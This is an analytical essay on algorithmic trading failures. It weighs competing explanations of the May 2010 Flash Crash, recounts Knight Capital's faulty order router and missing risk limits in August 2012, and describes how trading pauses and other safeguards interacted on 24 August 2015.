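The rule requiring continuous quotes was a kind of guarantee about each component of the market. Every market maker complied by always showing a price to buy and a price to sell, but the rule did not ensure that either price was useful.

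The NYSE's own pauses may have made matters worse for some shares. When the NYSE slowed trading in a share, orders could go to other venues. It slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10 pm, and the share fell to a penny on another venue 104 seconds later. Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15 pm, 83 seconds after the NYSE slowed trading in it. CME Group suggests that orders had moved to venues with fewer buyers, and the timing of both falls supports this. But this doesn't explain the fall in 3M, which CME Group also mentions, because 3M hit its low almost five minutes before the NYSE slowed trading in it.

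The whole stock market never paused, because the market-wide circuit breakers then in place required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow, which was down about 9% at its lowest point that day. Pausing trading in a single future had been enough to steady its price, but thousands of shares kept trading on venues with different safeguards.

About 2 billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 pm price. But over 20,000 trades in those 20 minutes, many of them for small investors, took place at prices 60% or more away from the securities' 2:40 pm prices. As firms checked their data and restarted their systems, buyers returned, and by about 3 pm most prices were realistic again.

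After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, agreed to cancel all of these trades and let the rest stand. An investor who had sold a share at a third of its earlier price therefore got it back, but one who had sold at half the earlier price did not. Many participants later told the regulators' staffs that the process had not been transparent.

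## The Flash Crash: competing explanations

The CFTC and SEC staffs attributed the crash to a nervous market, one very large automated sale and other programs' reactions to it. Economists, lawyers and the exchange have since argued over how much the sale mattered, and whether high-frequency traders, a breakdown of arbitrage or a London trader named Navinder Sarao mattered more. Researchers cannot rerun the afternoon, and as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, they have no access to the programs that were trading.

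### Was the sale large enough?

On 1 October 2010 CME Group defended both its market and the seller, Waddell & Reed. It said its markets had functioned properly all day and its automatic safeguards had worked as designed. The seller's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half its contracts while the price was rising.

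The 5% figure fits the program's rule, which made the program fall behind while volume was climbing. But total volume is a poor measure of selling pressure, because it includes every resale between high-frequency traders. By the staffs' figures, the program made over 40% of fundamental sellers' net sales before 2:45 pm. CME Group also had an obvious interest in defending its market, and a market can crash even if all its safeguards work as designed.

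Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the seller never sent marketable orders, which trade at once with a waiting buyer. If so, the program only offered contracts and waited, so it can't have used up the bids itself. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the sale using Waddell & Reed's own trading data in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019). Kirilenko and colleagues quote an earlier draft of that paper, in which Menkveld and Yueshen replied to Nanex that half of the sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. At least half of the orders therefore traded at once against existing bids.

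Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated how far a sale of that size would normally move the price, using a formula calibrated on about 400,000 large orders in US shares. They argue that a day in the index futures market is equivalent to about 225 days in a typical, less liquid share, so a sale can be large even if it is a small part of one day's volume. The formula predicts that the sale would lower the price by 0.61%, while the more conventional assumption, that selling 1% of the market lowers its price by 1%, predicts 0.03%. The price actually fell by 5.12%.

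Even the larger prediction covers only about an eighth of the fall. It is also for the whole order, and the program had sold less than half of that when the price hit its low. The formula is rough. When Kyle and Obizhaeva applied it to five crashes, it predicted almost twice the actual fall in 1929 and about half of it in 1987, but its largest error was for 2010. They point out that it ignores how quickly a seller trades and how fragile the market is, and they suggest that unusually fast selling made the 2010 fall larger.

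### Did high-frequency traders change their behaviour?

Kirilenko and colleagues had the most detailed records of who traded. For 3–6 May, they could see the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade, over 15,000 accounts in total. They classed 16 as high-frequency traders, and these accounted for about a third of trading volume on the first three days.

For each second, they compared the change in each group's holdings with the price changes in that second and the 20 before it. They measured the usual relationship on 3–5 May, then tested whether it differed on 6 May between 2:32 pm and the exchange's five-second pause. They found a significant change for the slower market makers but, overall, none for high-frequency traders. Neither group took on more risk than usual.

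High-frequency traders could still have done harm, because the same behaviour can have different effects when there are many waiting orders and when there are few. Even on the three ordinary days, these firms were quick to sell when a price was about to fall. They normally made about 34% of the sales that hit waiting bids, but 55% in the last 100 contracts before the best bid fell and only 15% in the first 100 after it. Other traders soon replace the bids on an ordinary day, but fewer and fewer did so on 6 May.

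The study's records also include only completed trades, so they can't show who cancelled their bids, which is how liquidity usually disappears. Because holdings and prices affect each other, Kirilenko and colleagues make no claim about which caused which.

In *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) came to a much harsher conclusion from 148 smaller crashes in 37 large French shares in 2013. In their data, high-frequency traders used up liquidity when it was scarcest, and slower traders supplied it. Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies define high-frequency traders. In their E-mini study, Kirilenko and colleagues picked out accounts that kept their holdings near zero. Bellia and colleagues used the French regulator's classification, which depends on how quickly a firm cancels or changes its orders and so also includes investment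 banks that build up positions. They traced the start of most crashes to those banks and their clients. Kirilenko and colleagues might have classed such a bank as an opportunistic trader.

### A breakdown between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen think the main problem may have been that arbitrage stopped working. Arbitrage normally lets a large seller in one market reach buyers in others, so without it the seller has only the local buyers.

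Menkveld and Yueshen studied the gaps between prices on different venues. Menkveld reports in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that these gaps became abnormally wide seconds before prices crashed, both between the E-mini and the SPY fund and in the 31 worst-hit shares of the index. Yueshen adds in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares where the gaps appeared first were also the first to crash. At the widest point, the E-mini could be bought for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that selling at such poor prices cost Waddell & Reed between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

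They call their evidence "suggestive", and the timing is a problem. A 2015 draft of their paper, as cited by Aldrich and colleagues, dated the breakdown to about 2:44:27 pm, a minute before the low but more than two minutes after the steep fall began. A breakdown at that time could explain why prices fell so far, but not why the fall started. Wide gaps can also be an effect of the fall, since some quotes are always slightly out of date when prices move quickly.

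Aldrich and colleagues checked whether the two markets were still connected. Right up to the pause, orders for SPY responded to E-mini price changes within 7 to 8 milliseconds, about as fast as on the rest of the day, so a technical disconnection is unlikely. They suspect that arbitrageurs had instead reached their position limits. An arbitrageur's overall risk is small, but the firms that guarantee the trades limit the holdings in each market. Usually the arbitrageur's trades go in both directions and roughly cancel out, but in a long one-way fall the holdings keep growing until they reach the limits. If this is what happened, limits that protected individual firms also cut off the seller from buyers in the other market. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active opportunistic traders had built up large E-mini holdings, which fits this idea, but nobody has shown that they reached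 a limit.

The same study found a fault in the public feed of share prices. From 2:42:45 pm, some off-exchange SPY trades appeared in the feed late, and for three and a half minutes they were not marked as late. The feed therefore jumped between current prices and older, higher ones. On 6 May, reported SPY prices differed by more than 50 cents within 878 quarter-second intervals. None of the other 33 days in the sample had more than one such interval. A market maker's program that relied on this feed might sensibly have stopped trading.

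This could also mean that the exchange's pause deserves less credit for stopping the fall. Aldrich and colleagues found that prices kept falling after E-mini trading resumed and turned upwards only about 15 seconds later, when the late reports had also briefly stopped. They treat the idea as preliminary, since heavy trading may have caused the delays. The delays also began after the steep fall did, and nobody knows how many programs used the feed.

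### Was there a warning in the order flow?

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* (2010), looked for the cause in the hours before the sale. Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, and a long run of one-sided orders may come from such people. The three economists call this toxic order flow and measure it with VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. They divide trading into buckets of equal volume, estimate how much of each came from active buyers and how much from active sellers, and average the imbalance:

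VPIN = average of |buys − sells| ÷ bucket size

For example, a bucket of 50,000 contracts with 30,000 buys and 20,000 sells scores 0.2. They report that VPIN rose in the hours and days before the crash, which would have given market makers a growing reason to leave.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that VPIN peaked only after the crash and was a poor predictor of short-run volatility. Its predictive power came mostly from its link to trading intensity. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate.

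VPIN infers buys and sells from price changes, so if the price rises during an interval, it counts most of the volume as buying. Large price swings can then look like one-sided trading even when the orders are balanced. In *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* (2015), Andersen and Bondarenko used quotes to work out more accurately which side had started each E-mini trade. They concluded that VPIN predicts volatility only because volatility makes it misclassify trades. Their case is more convincing because they checked the measure against better data. Even if VPIN worked, it would show only that the market was fragile, which the drop in E-mini buy orders before the sale had already shown more directly.

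### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his house near London's Heathrow Airport. Many people marvelled that one man could have caused the crash from there (Fortune, 2016). US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the criminal complaint, his program typically placed orders to sell 600 contracts at each of four prices, from the fourth to the seventh best in the book. These prices were close enough to the market for other traders to see the orders, but far enough away that the orders were unlikely to be filled.

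The CFTC alleged that on 6 May Sarao's orders put $170 million to over $200 million of downward pressure on the price. For a time, they made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book and almost equalled the whole buy side. Clearfield and Weatherall's *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* (Nautilus, 2015) quotes the CFTC's claim that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash. Peterson's *More on “Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?”* (2015) puts his alleged profits from spoofing at $40 million. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but spoofing is a crime whether or not a crash follows.

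The government's expert, the economist Terrence Hendershott, had concluded that large imbalances deep in the order book affect later prices. Aldrich and colleagues tested this on 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011 by comparing the imbalance at each price level with the price change over the next five seconds. They found that orders to sell an extra 2,400 contracts at Sarao's usual levels lowered the price by 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percent. Even if Sarao had produced that effect every five seconds for three and a half minutes, the total would have been less than 0.6 basis points, while the price fell about 500 basis points in the crash. The effect was also statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May itself, as one would expect if Sarao happened to be active on a day when something else made prices fall.

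This is strong evidence against Sarao as the main cause, though it doesn't clear him completely. The estimate is an average, mostly from ordinary days, and the same orders might matter more when the other side of the book is nearly empty. Aldrich and colleagues accept that some programs may have withdrawn in response to imbalances deep in the book. But Sarao allegedly placed similar orders on many other days, and none of them had a comparable crash. They argue that he couldn't have foreseen this one, which mattered in court because US sentencing guidelines count the losses that an offender could reasonably have foreseen.

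### Rebuilding the crash in a simulation

In a simulation, researchers can remove one trader or add a safeguard and run the market again. *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”* (Lee, Cheng and Koh, 2011) reports nine simulations of 6 May run to test price limits. Aldrich and colleagues built a much smaller model with three agents.

One agent stands for all ordinary traders. At each step, it either trades a contract or adds an order to the book, choosing at random between buying and selling. The other two are high-frequency traders. If the price has fallen by at least two ticks (the smallest possible price moves) over the last two steps, they sell to every buyer at the best bid and then place new orders around a lower price. They do the reverse when the price rises. To add a large seller, the model raises the ordinary agent's chance of selling from 50% to 54% whenever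 it trades.

Each run covers about 17 minutes. A run counts as a crash if the price rises or falls by more than 5% within a minute.

| Share of steps given to the ordinary agent | Crashes in 100 runs without a large seller | Crashes in 100 runs with a large seller |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 11 | 22 |
| 60% | 45 | 54 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 30% | 70 | 81 |
| 10% | 80 | 92 |

In this model the large seller makes crashes more likely, but the share of high-frequency trading matters much more. When ordinary traders take 80% of the steps, even a market with a large seller hardly ever crashes. When they take half, most runs crash even without a large seller.

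The model shows that these ingredients are enough to produce a crash, but not that they produced the one in 2010. Its high-frequency traders follow a rule designed to chase price moves, and nothing limits their holdings, whereas the real firms kept theirs small. Real markets also don't crash in half of all 17-minute periods, so the realistic settings must be near the top of the table, where 100 runs are too few to tell 0% from 2%. The model can't test whether spoofing matters, because none of its agents looks at how many orders are waiting deep in the book.

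### Which explanations need programs to interact?

The only explanation that involves no interaction between algorithms is that a single seller used up the waiting bids while everyone else traded as usual. Kyle and Obizhaeva's figures count against it. They estimated their formula from real orders, so the predicted fall of 0.61% already includes other traders' normal reactions to a large sale. Something unusual has to explain the rest of the fall. Speed alone could explain it, if the buyers who would have held on to the contracts needed more than 13 minutes to arrive. But the selling program's speed depended on volume, which other programs were raising by reselling the contracts.

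The explanation that blames Sarao depends on interaction more than any other, although it seems to need only one culprit. If his orders never traded, they could lower the price only by changing what other people or programs did. The explanations based on arbitrage and late prices also require several programs, most of them taking reasonable precautions, and the one based on VPIN requires market makers who react to other people's orders.

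Clearfield and Weatherall think it is a mistake to look for a single cause. They compare the market to a sandpile so steep that any grain can start an avalanche, so the seller, Sarao or something else could have set off the crash. They are right that most of these explanations are compatible, but a nervous market doesn't always crash. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled a record number of messages and prices followed a similar path for much of the afternoon, yet trading stayed orderly. The trigger probably mattered too, since Waddell & Reed's earlier, slower sale had not caused a flash crash.

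Most likely, the sale started the steep fall, other programs' reactions made it several times deeper, and Sarao's orders added little. The evidence isn't enough to work out how much of the 5% fall each one caused, and the causes may have multiplied each other's effects rather than adding up.

A full record of cancelled orders, with the account behind each, would help to settle the matter. If market makers removed their bids as the sale sped up, that would support the staffs' account. If they removed them just after 2:42:45 pm, the late prices would look more important. If they removed them whenever Sarao's orders appeared, the case against him would be much stronger. Access to the programs themselves would also help. Researchers could run them together in a copy of the market, first with the large sale and then without it, and then repeat the sale with the other programs unable to react.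 If the price still fell by 5% in that last run, one large seller would have been enough to cause the fall.

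## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012: a faulty order router

Most of the programs in the Flash Crash seem to have followed their instructions, but on the morning of 1 August 2012, an order router at the US trading firm Knight Capital clearly did not. It made over 4 million trades in response to 212 small customer orders. In about 45 minutes it traded more than 397 million shares, and Knight lost over $460 million.

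The most detailed account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so they were never tested at trial.

Knight was a market maker that also executed orders for other brokers, and it generally accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, accounted for 1% or more by itself. SMARS took each incoming "parent" order and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other venues, depending on how many shares were available there.

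### A retired function and a reused flag

SMARS had once included a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where the router could still run it.

Power Peg originally relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded for each parent order and stopped the code once the order was full. This was a damping loop, because every trade brought the program closer to stopping. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's sequence of steps so that another application could use it. After the move, Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was full, but Knight did not retest it.

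Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time. The router should stop after ten child orders, but without a working counter it keeps sending them for as long as somebody is willing to sell. The customer still gets 1,000 shares, and Knight owns the rest.

The NYSE planned to start the Retail Liquidity Program, a new system for small investors' orders, on 1 August 2012. Brokers had little time to prepare. Gandel (2012), in *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*, points out that the program had been approved only a month earlier, and that the NYSE issued three other trading rule changes on the day it started.

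Knight wrote new code for SMARS to replace Power Peg. To switch it on, Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had previously switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if no server still had the old code.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one of them, so "yes" would still activate Power Peg on that server. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

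### Ninety-seven e-mails and a rollback

The first signs of the fault came at about 8:01 am, when SMARS processed some early-trading orders for the new program and an internal system began sending automatic e-mails. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30 am, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

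When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly while the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled but did not pass this information to SMARS. Over the 45 minutes, the router averaged almost 1,500 trades a second, of about 100 shares each. It made roughly 19,000 trades for every customer order.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Going back to the last working version is a common response to a bad software update, but here that version contained Power Peg, which had presumably done no harm in July because no orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Now such orders were arriving, and the seven servers began to malfunction in the same way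 as the eighth.

By the time Knight stopped the router, it had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others. It then had to reverse these trades. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) reports that the losses appear to have come from selling overvalued shares back into the market at lower prices. The final loss of over $460 million was about 7% of the combined value of the unwanted positions.

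Knight's own shares lost about three-quarters of their value in two days. According to a notice from Knight Capital Group (2012), customers and trading partners also lost confidence in the firm, and the resulting shortage of cash threatened its ability to continue. On 6 August several investors agreed to provide $400 million in return for stock convertible into about 267 million shares, at roughly $1.50 each. Knight merged with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013.

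### Why Knight's own limits did not stop it

Knight's unwanted shares went into an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a position limit of $2 million. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed that limit within the first second, and by the end they were over 3,000 times the limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it did not stop the router.

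Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. Their monitor, PMON, showed trades only after they had happened and relied entirely on people watching it, since it sent no automatic alerts. It did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them already. During very heavy trading, it also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. Staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions in the 33 Account had come from, because the account held positions from several sources.

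As a third safeguard, when a parent order arrived, Knight's system capped the price of the resulting child orders at 9.5% above the best offer for purchases, or 9.5% below the best bid for sales. The cap did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened and meant to send to the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of this kind. It would have given only partial protection anyway, because the router could have kept buying a share indefinitely while its price stayed within the range.

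Knight lacked two simpler controls. The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. This check would have caught the fault as soon as the router sent more shares than a customer had ordered, whatever the cause. Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, a control engineers often call a kill switch. Another trading group at Knight already had an automatic one, which shut down certain strategies when they exceeded a loss limit.

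Even a generous limit on the whole firm's positions would have prevented most of the loss. At the average pace of that morning, a limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, and a limit of $1 billion after almost seven minutes. If losses had stayed in proportion to positions, they would have been about $7 million and $69 million respectively. These figures are rough, since the pace probably increased after the rollback.

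### The Market Access Rule

US law already required such limits. The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, and brokers had to comply with most of it by July 2011 and all of it by that November. The rule applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or with their own money. With limited exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), so a broker usually can't leave the checking to its customers.

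The SEC found that Knight fell short on every main requirement:

| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Controls that block orders once a customer or the firm exceeds a preset credit or capital limit | Position limits for some groups, which ignored orders still waiting to trade, and no firm-wide limit that could block orders |
| Controls that block erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders of the wrong price or size | Checks before orders reached SMARS, but no adequate check on what left it |
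| A written description of the controls | An incomplete document, which left out one important trading desk until July 2012 |
| Regular reviews of whether the controls were effective | Reviews that did not consider whether SMARS might malfunction |
| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls complied | A certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply |

Knight's first review mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. That is a reasonable way to find broken controls, but it can't identify missing ones.

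Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011, one of its desks accidentally used data from a weekend disaster recovery test to produce real quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight made several changes to that system and its checklist but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under Rule 15c3-5. In partial defence of Knight, the law firm WilmerHale notes in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on what the rule required. Some of the charges, such as the failure to have a second technician check new code, resembled requirements in a separate regulation that the SEC proposed only in March 2013. But Rule 15c3-5 explicitly required firms to block orders that exceeded a capital limit, and complying with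 that requirement alone would have prevented most of the loss.

A firm-level limit large enough for a big market maker's normal business can still let the firm overwhelm trading in a small company's stock. Kill switches can also do harm if many firms use them at once, as in the Flash Crash. Disconnecting only the faulty system reduces this problem. In Knight's case, that would have removed a router handling about 1% of US trading instead of a firm handling about 10%.

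### What the exchanges did

The NYSE investigated irregular trading in 148 stocks and said its circuit breakers had operated normally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). Yet trading paused in only five stocks, as Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak report in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*.

The design of these pauses helps to explain why there were so few. The SEC's bulletin *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* describes the version introduced in 2010 for larger companies' shares and certain funds. A stock had to move by 10% or more within five minutes, so a price that drifted by the same amount over half an hour would not trigger a pause. The pauses also operated only from 9:45 am, to avoid disrupting the opening. If those hours still applied in 2012, the router had 15 minutes before any pause could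 begin, a third of the whole episode. In any case, a pause in one stock did nothing to stop the router from trading in the others. (Exchange-wide price bands, which replaced these pauses, had not yet come into use.)

The exchanges' other remedy was to cancel trades. After the Flash Crash, the SEC approved fixed rules for this, set out in a Federal Register notice (2010). In an incident involving 20 or more stocks, exchanges would cancel only trades at least 30% away from a reference price. For five to 19 stocks, the threshold was 10%. In smaller incidents, it was normally between 3% and 10%, depending on the share price. An exchange had more discretion after a malfunction only if its own system had failed, not a customer's.

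Under these rules, a firm that made the same mistake in more stocks could get less of its money back. The NYSE cancelled trades in six stocks, and Knight had to keep its other trades. *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012), a post by the advocacy group Better Markets, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Knight wanted to cancel more trades but the SEC held to the rules. In 2010, before the SEC approved the rules, Knight had argued for a system based on principles instead of numerical thresholds.

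The strict threshold protected everyone who had traded with Knight in good faith, and it reduced the uncertainty about cancellations that had worried firms in the Flash Crash. Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC, said that the circuit breakers had helped limit the impact and that the cancellation rules had given the market certainty (CMS, *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue*, 2012). Her claim about the cancellation rules is the stronger one, since few stocks paused. She later said that the SEC had no concrete plans to change those rules (Financial Planning, *Schapiro: No “Concrete Plan” to Alter Erroneous Trade Rules*).

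### How far the error spread

Knight's trades moved prices, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. In 75 stocks, the firm accounted for more than 20% of trading volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of these, it accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak's most extreme example is Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares reached $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before.

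Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, found that stocks in which Knight built up large positions moved by about 4% in the direction of its trades and became much harder to trade. Prices and spreads took a day to return to normal, but trading costs for large institutions stayed higher for over a week. Linn and Kapadia (2019), in *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity*, found that the disturbance also affected options, which are contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Spreads on options for the affected stocks widened by as much as a third.

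Unlike the Flash Crash, the failure was a disaster mainly for Knight. It hardly affected the wider market, and the S&P 500 ended the day only 0.3% lower.

### Was this a failure of composition?

By the tests used for the other cases, Knight's failure was not one of independently deployed algorithms failing together. Its router, SMARS, did not work as Knight intended, and would have kept sending unwanted orders even if no other program had reacted to them. Power Peg needed somebody to trade with, but it did not need a rival's price or a rise in volume to keep it going. The booksellers' prices spiralled because two working programs kept raising them in response to each other, whereas Knight's router had lost the feedback that should have stopped it.

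Other firms' reactions may still have affected the size of the loss. If market makers moved their prices or withdrew when they saw Knight's orders, Knight would have paid more for what it bought and received less for what it sold. The fall in liquidity fits this explanation, but Knight's own orders could also have caused it by using up the waiting bids and offers.

There is a better case for calling it a failure of composition inside Knight. Power Peg had worked with its original counter, the new code worked on the seven servers that had it, and the reused flag would have been harmless if the technician had updated all eight. The failure came from combining pieces that different people had changed over nine years without checking what else depended on them.

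But Knight owned all these pieces, so it could have tested them together. One test order with the flag set to "yes", sent through the eighth server to a simulated exchange, would have exposed the fault. The SEC concluded that a retest in 2005 or a second check of the new installation could also have exposed it. Neither bookseller could have run an equivalent test, because each had access to only one of the two programs.

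## Safeguards that interacted: trading pauses in 2015 and automatic liquidations in 2025

Knight's losses grew because its own limits were missing or disconnected. By the morning of 24 August 2015, the US stock market had many safeguards that regulators and trading firms had added since 2010, and most of them worked as designed. But several discouraged buyers from entering a falling market, and one slowed the recovery.

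Trading pauses and automatic liquidations are themselves narrow algorithms. Each reads prices or positions, applies a fixed rule and changes what other programs can do next. A pause in one share, for example, protects people trading that share but also removes a price that another program may be using to value a fund.

### Limit Up-Limit Down

The main safeguard for single shares was the Limit Up-Limit Down rule. It took effect in April 2013 and replaced the pauses introduced after the Flash Crash. Those pauses began only after a price had moved too far, whereas the new rule was meant to prevent trades at extreme prices.

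According to the LULD Operating Committee, which runs the rule for the exchanges, a central data processor averages a share's trade prices over the previous five minutes. It then sets a price band around that average. The band is 5% either way for large companies' shares and the more heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others. If the average is $25, a large company's share can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25.

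If the cheapest offer falls to $23.75, the share enters a limit state. Trading continues, but unless buyers take or sellers cancel every offer at that price within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it on every venue for at least five minutes. The same rule applies in reverse if the highest bid rises to $26.25. Most limit states never lead to a pause, and over 90% end in less than five seconds, according to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019).

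The price band moves down with the price, as the 12-point limit on E-mini orders did in the Flash Crash. A share that loses 1% a minute is only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it can lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without triggering a trading pause. This is partly intentional, since bad news can justify a large fall.

### 24 August 2015

Asian share prices had fallen sharply overnight. Before the US stock market opened, the E-mini reached its limit of 5% below Friday's close, and trading in it stopped from 9:25 to 9:30 am. The SPY fund opened 5.2% down, was 7.8% down by 9:35, and was back above its opening price by 9:40. These figures come from an SEC staff research note summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

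In the first half hour, the volume of market orders on the NYSE was 6.5 times its usual level, and many of these orders seem to have begun as stop-loss orders. In the opening minutes, exchange-traded funds and similar products had less than a tenth of their usual depth. About a fifth of these products fell by more than 20% at some point that day.

Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) counted 1,278 trading pauses on August 24, 2015, compared with 39 on a typical day, in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a report for the NYSE. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products and 220 were in other securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The affected products paused more than three times each on average, while 80% of exchange-traded products never paused.

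One explanation is that market makers lacked the share prices they needed to value the funds. A market maker normally values a fund using the prices of the shares it holds, and hedges a purchase of the fund by selling those shares. That morning, trading in some shares had paused, and many others had not yet opened on the NYSE, which can delay a share's opening when sellers far outnumber buyers. By 9:40, the NYSE had opened only 54% of its securities. Without current prices, market makers quoted cautiously or withdrew, fund prices fell, and trading in the funds then paused too. Late openings probably mattered more than pauses in shares, since there were only about 220 pauses outside the funds all day.

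The evidence supports this explanation only in part. QQQ, a large fund that holds only Nasdaq-listed shares, traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, even though all the shares it held had opened at exactly 9:30. Funds that hold foreign shares trade normally every day while the foreign markets are closed. Missing prices may have made the falls worse, but a fund could fall far below the value of its holdings even when none of their prices were missing.

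In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) compared 926 funds, 231 of which had paused. They sorted the funds into quarters on each of several measures. Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds that lost the most depth were five times as likely as those that lost the least. The largest difference was that funds that normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that did so least.

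This suggests that many people were trying to sell the US stock market as a whole and used funds to do it. The result for depth is more convincing than the one for volume, because Gerig and Murphy measured depth in the first minute of trading but volume over the whole first hour. Some of that volume came after a fund's first pause and can't have caused the pause. They also report that four of their measures perfectly separated 20 very similar funds into those that paused and those that didn't, but four measures can easily fit 20 cases by chance.

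### Why market makers held back

Market makers told the NYSE's researchers that they would have bought more if safeguards had not made buying difficult or risky. Several of these safeguards were responses to earlier failures.

| Safeguard | Its purpose | Its effect on market makers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% limit on index futures | To slow a falling futures market | They couldn't readily hedge by selling futures at the limit |
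| 15-minute halt of the whole market after a 7% fall | To give everyone time to think | They feared having to hold what they had bought through a halt |
| Cancellation of trades at mistaken prices | To undo obvious errors | They feared that exchanges would cancel only one side of a deal |
| Risk limits under the Market Access Rule | To stop a broker's runaway program | Some had to wait for a person to override the limit |
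| Firms' own checks for faulty data | To avoid trading on wrong prices | Programs probably mistook real prices for errors and stopped |
| Limits on short selling after a 10% fall | To restrain selling in a falling share | They had more trouble hedging the funds they bought |

During the 2010 Flash Crash, firms had already worried that exchanges would cancel some of their trades but not the offsetting ones. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, a market maker buys 100 shares of a fund at $96.00 and resells them at $96.10, for a profit of $10. If the price is back at $103 when the exchange cancels only the purchase, the market maker has to replace the shares at that price and loses $690. Exchanges ended up cancelling very few trades on August 24, 2015, but market makers could not have known that at 9:35 that morning.

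These complaints call for caution, because market makers benefit from looser rules and it is more comfortable to blame a rule than to admit fearing losses. One participant interviewed for the same report doubted that exemptions from the short-selling limits would persuade anyone to "catch a falling knife". Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, also found no sign that those limits had contributed. The complaints about automatic limits and data checks are more convincing, because these controls can stop a program even if its owner wants to keep buying.

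### Pauses on the way up

In 2015 the price bands that triggered trading pauses were twice as wide during the first 15 minutes of trading, so a heavily traded fund could fall 10% before it paused. At 9:45 the band narrowed to 5%, so the price could take longer to recover than it had taken to fall. One market maker described this as "elevator down" and "stairs up". For example, if a fund dropped from $50 to $45 just before 9:45 and buyers then returned quickly, it would hit its upper limit at $47.25, pause, reopen, and hit the next limit at about $49.61.

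Over 60% of the day's pauses interrupted rising prices, and 88% of those (more than half of all pauses) came after the bands narrowed at 9:45. The rule treated rises and falls alike, which seems fair when a share is near its normal price, but here it held many shares near wrong prices.

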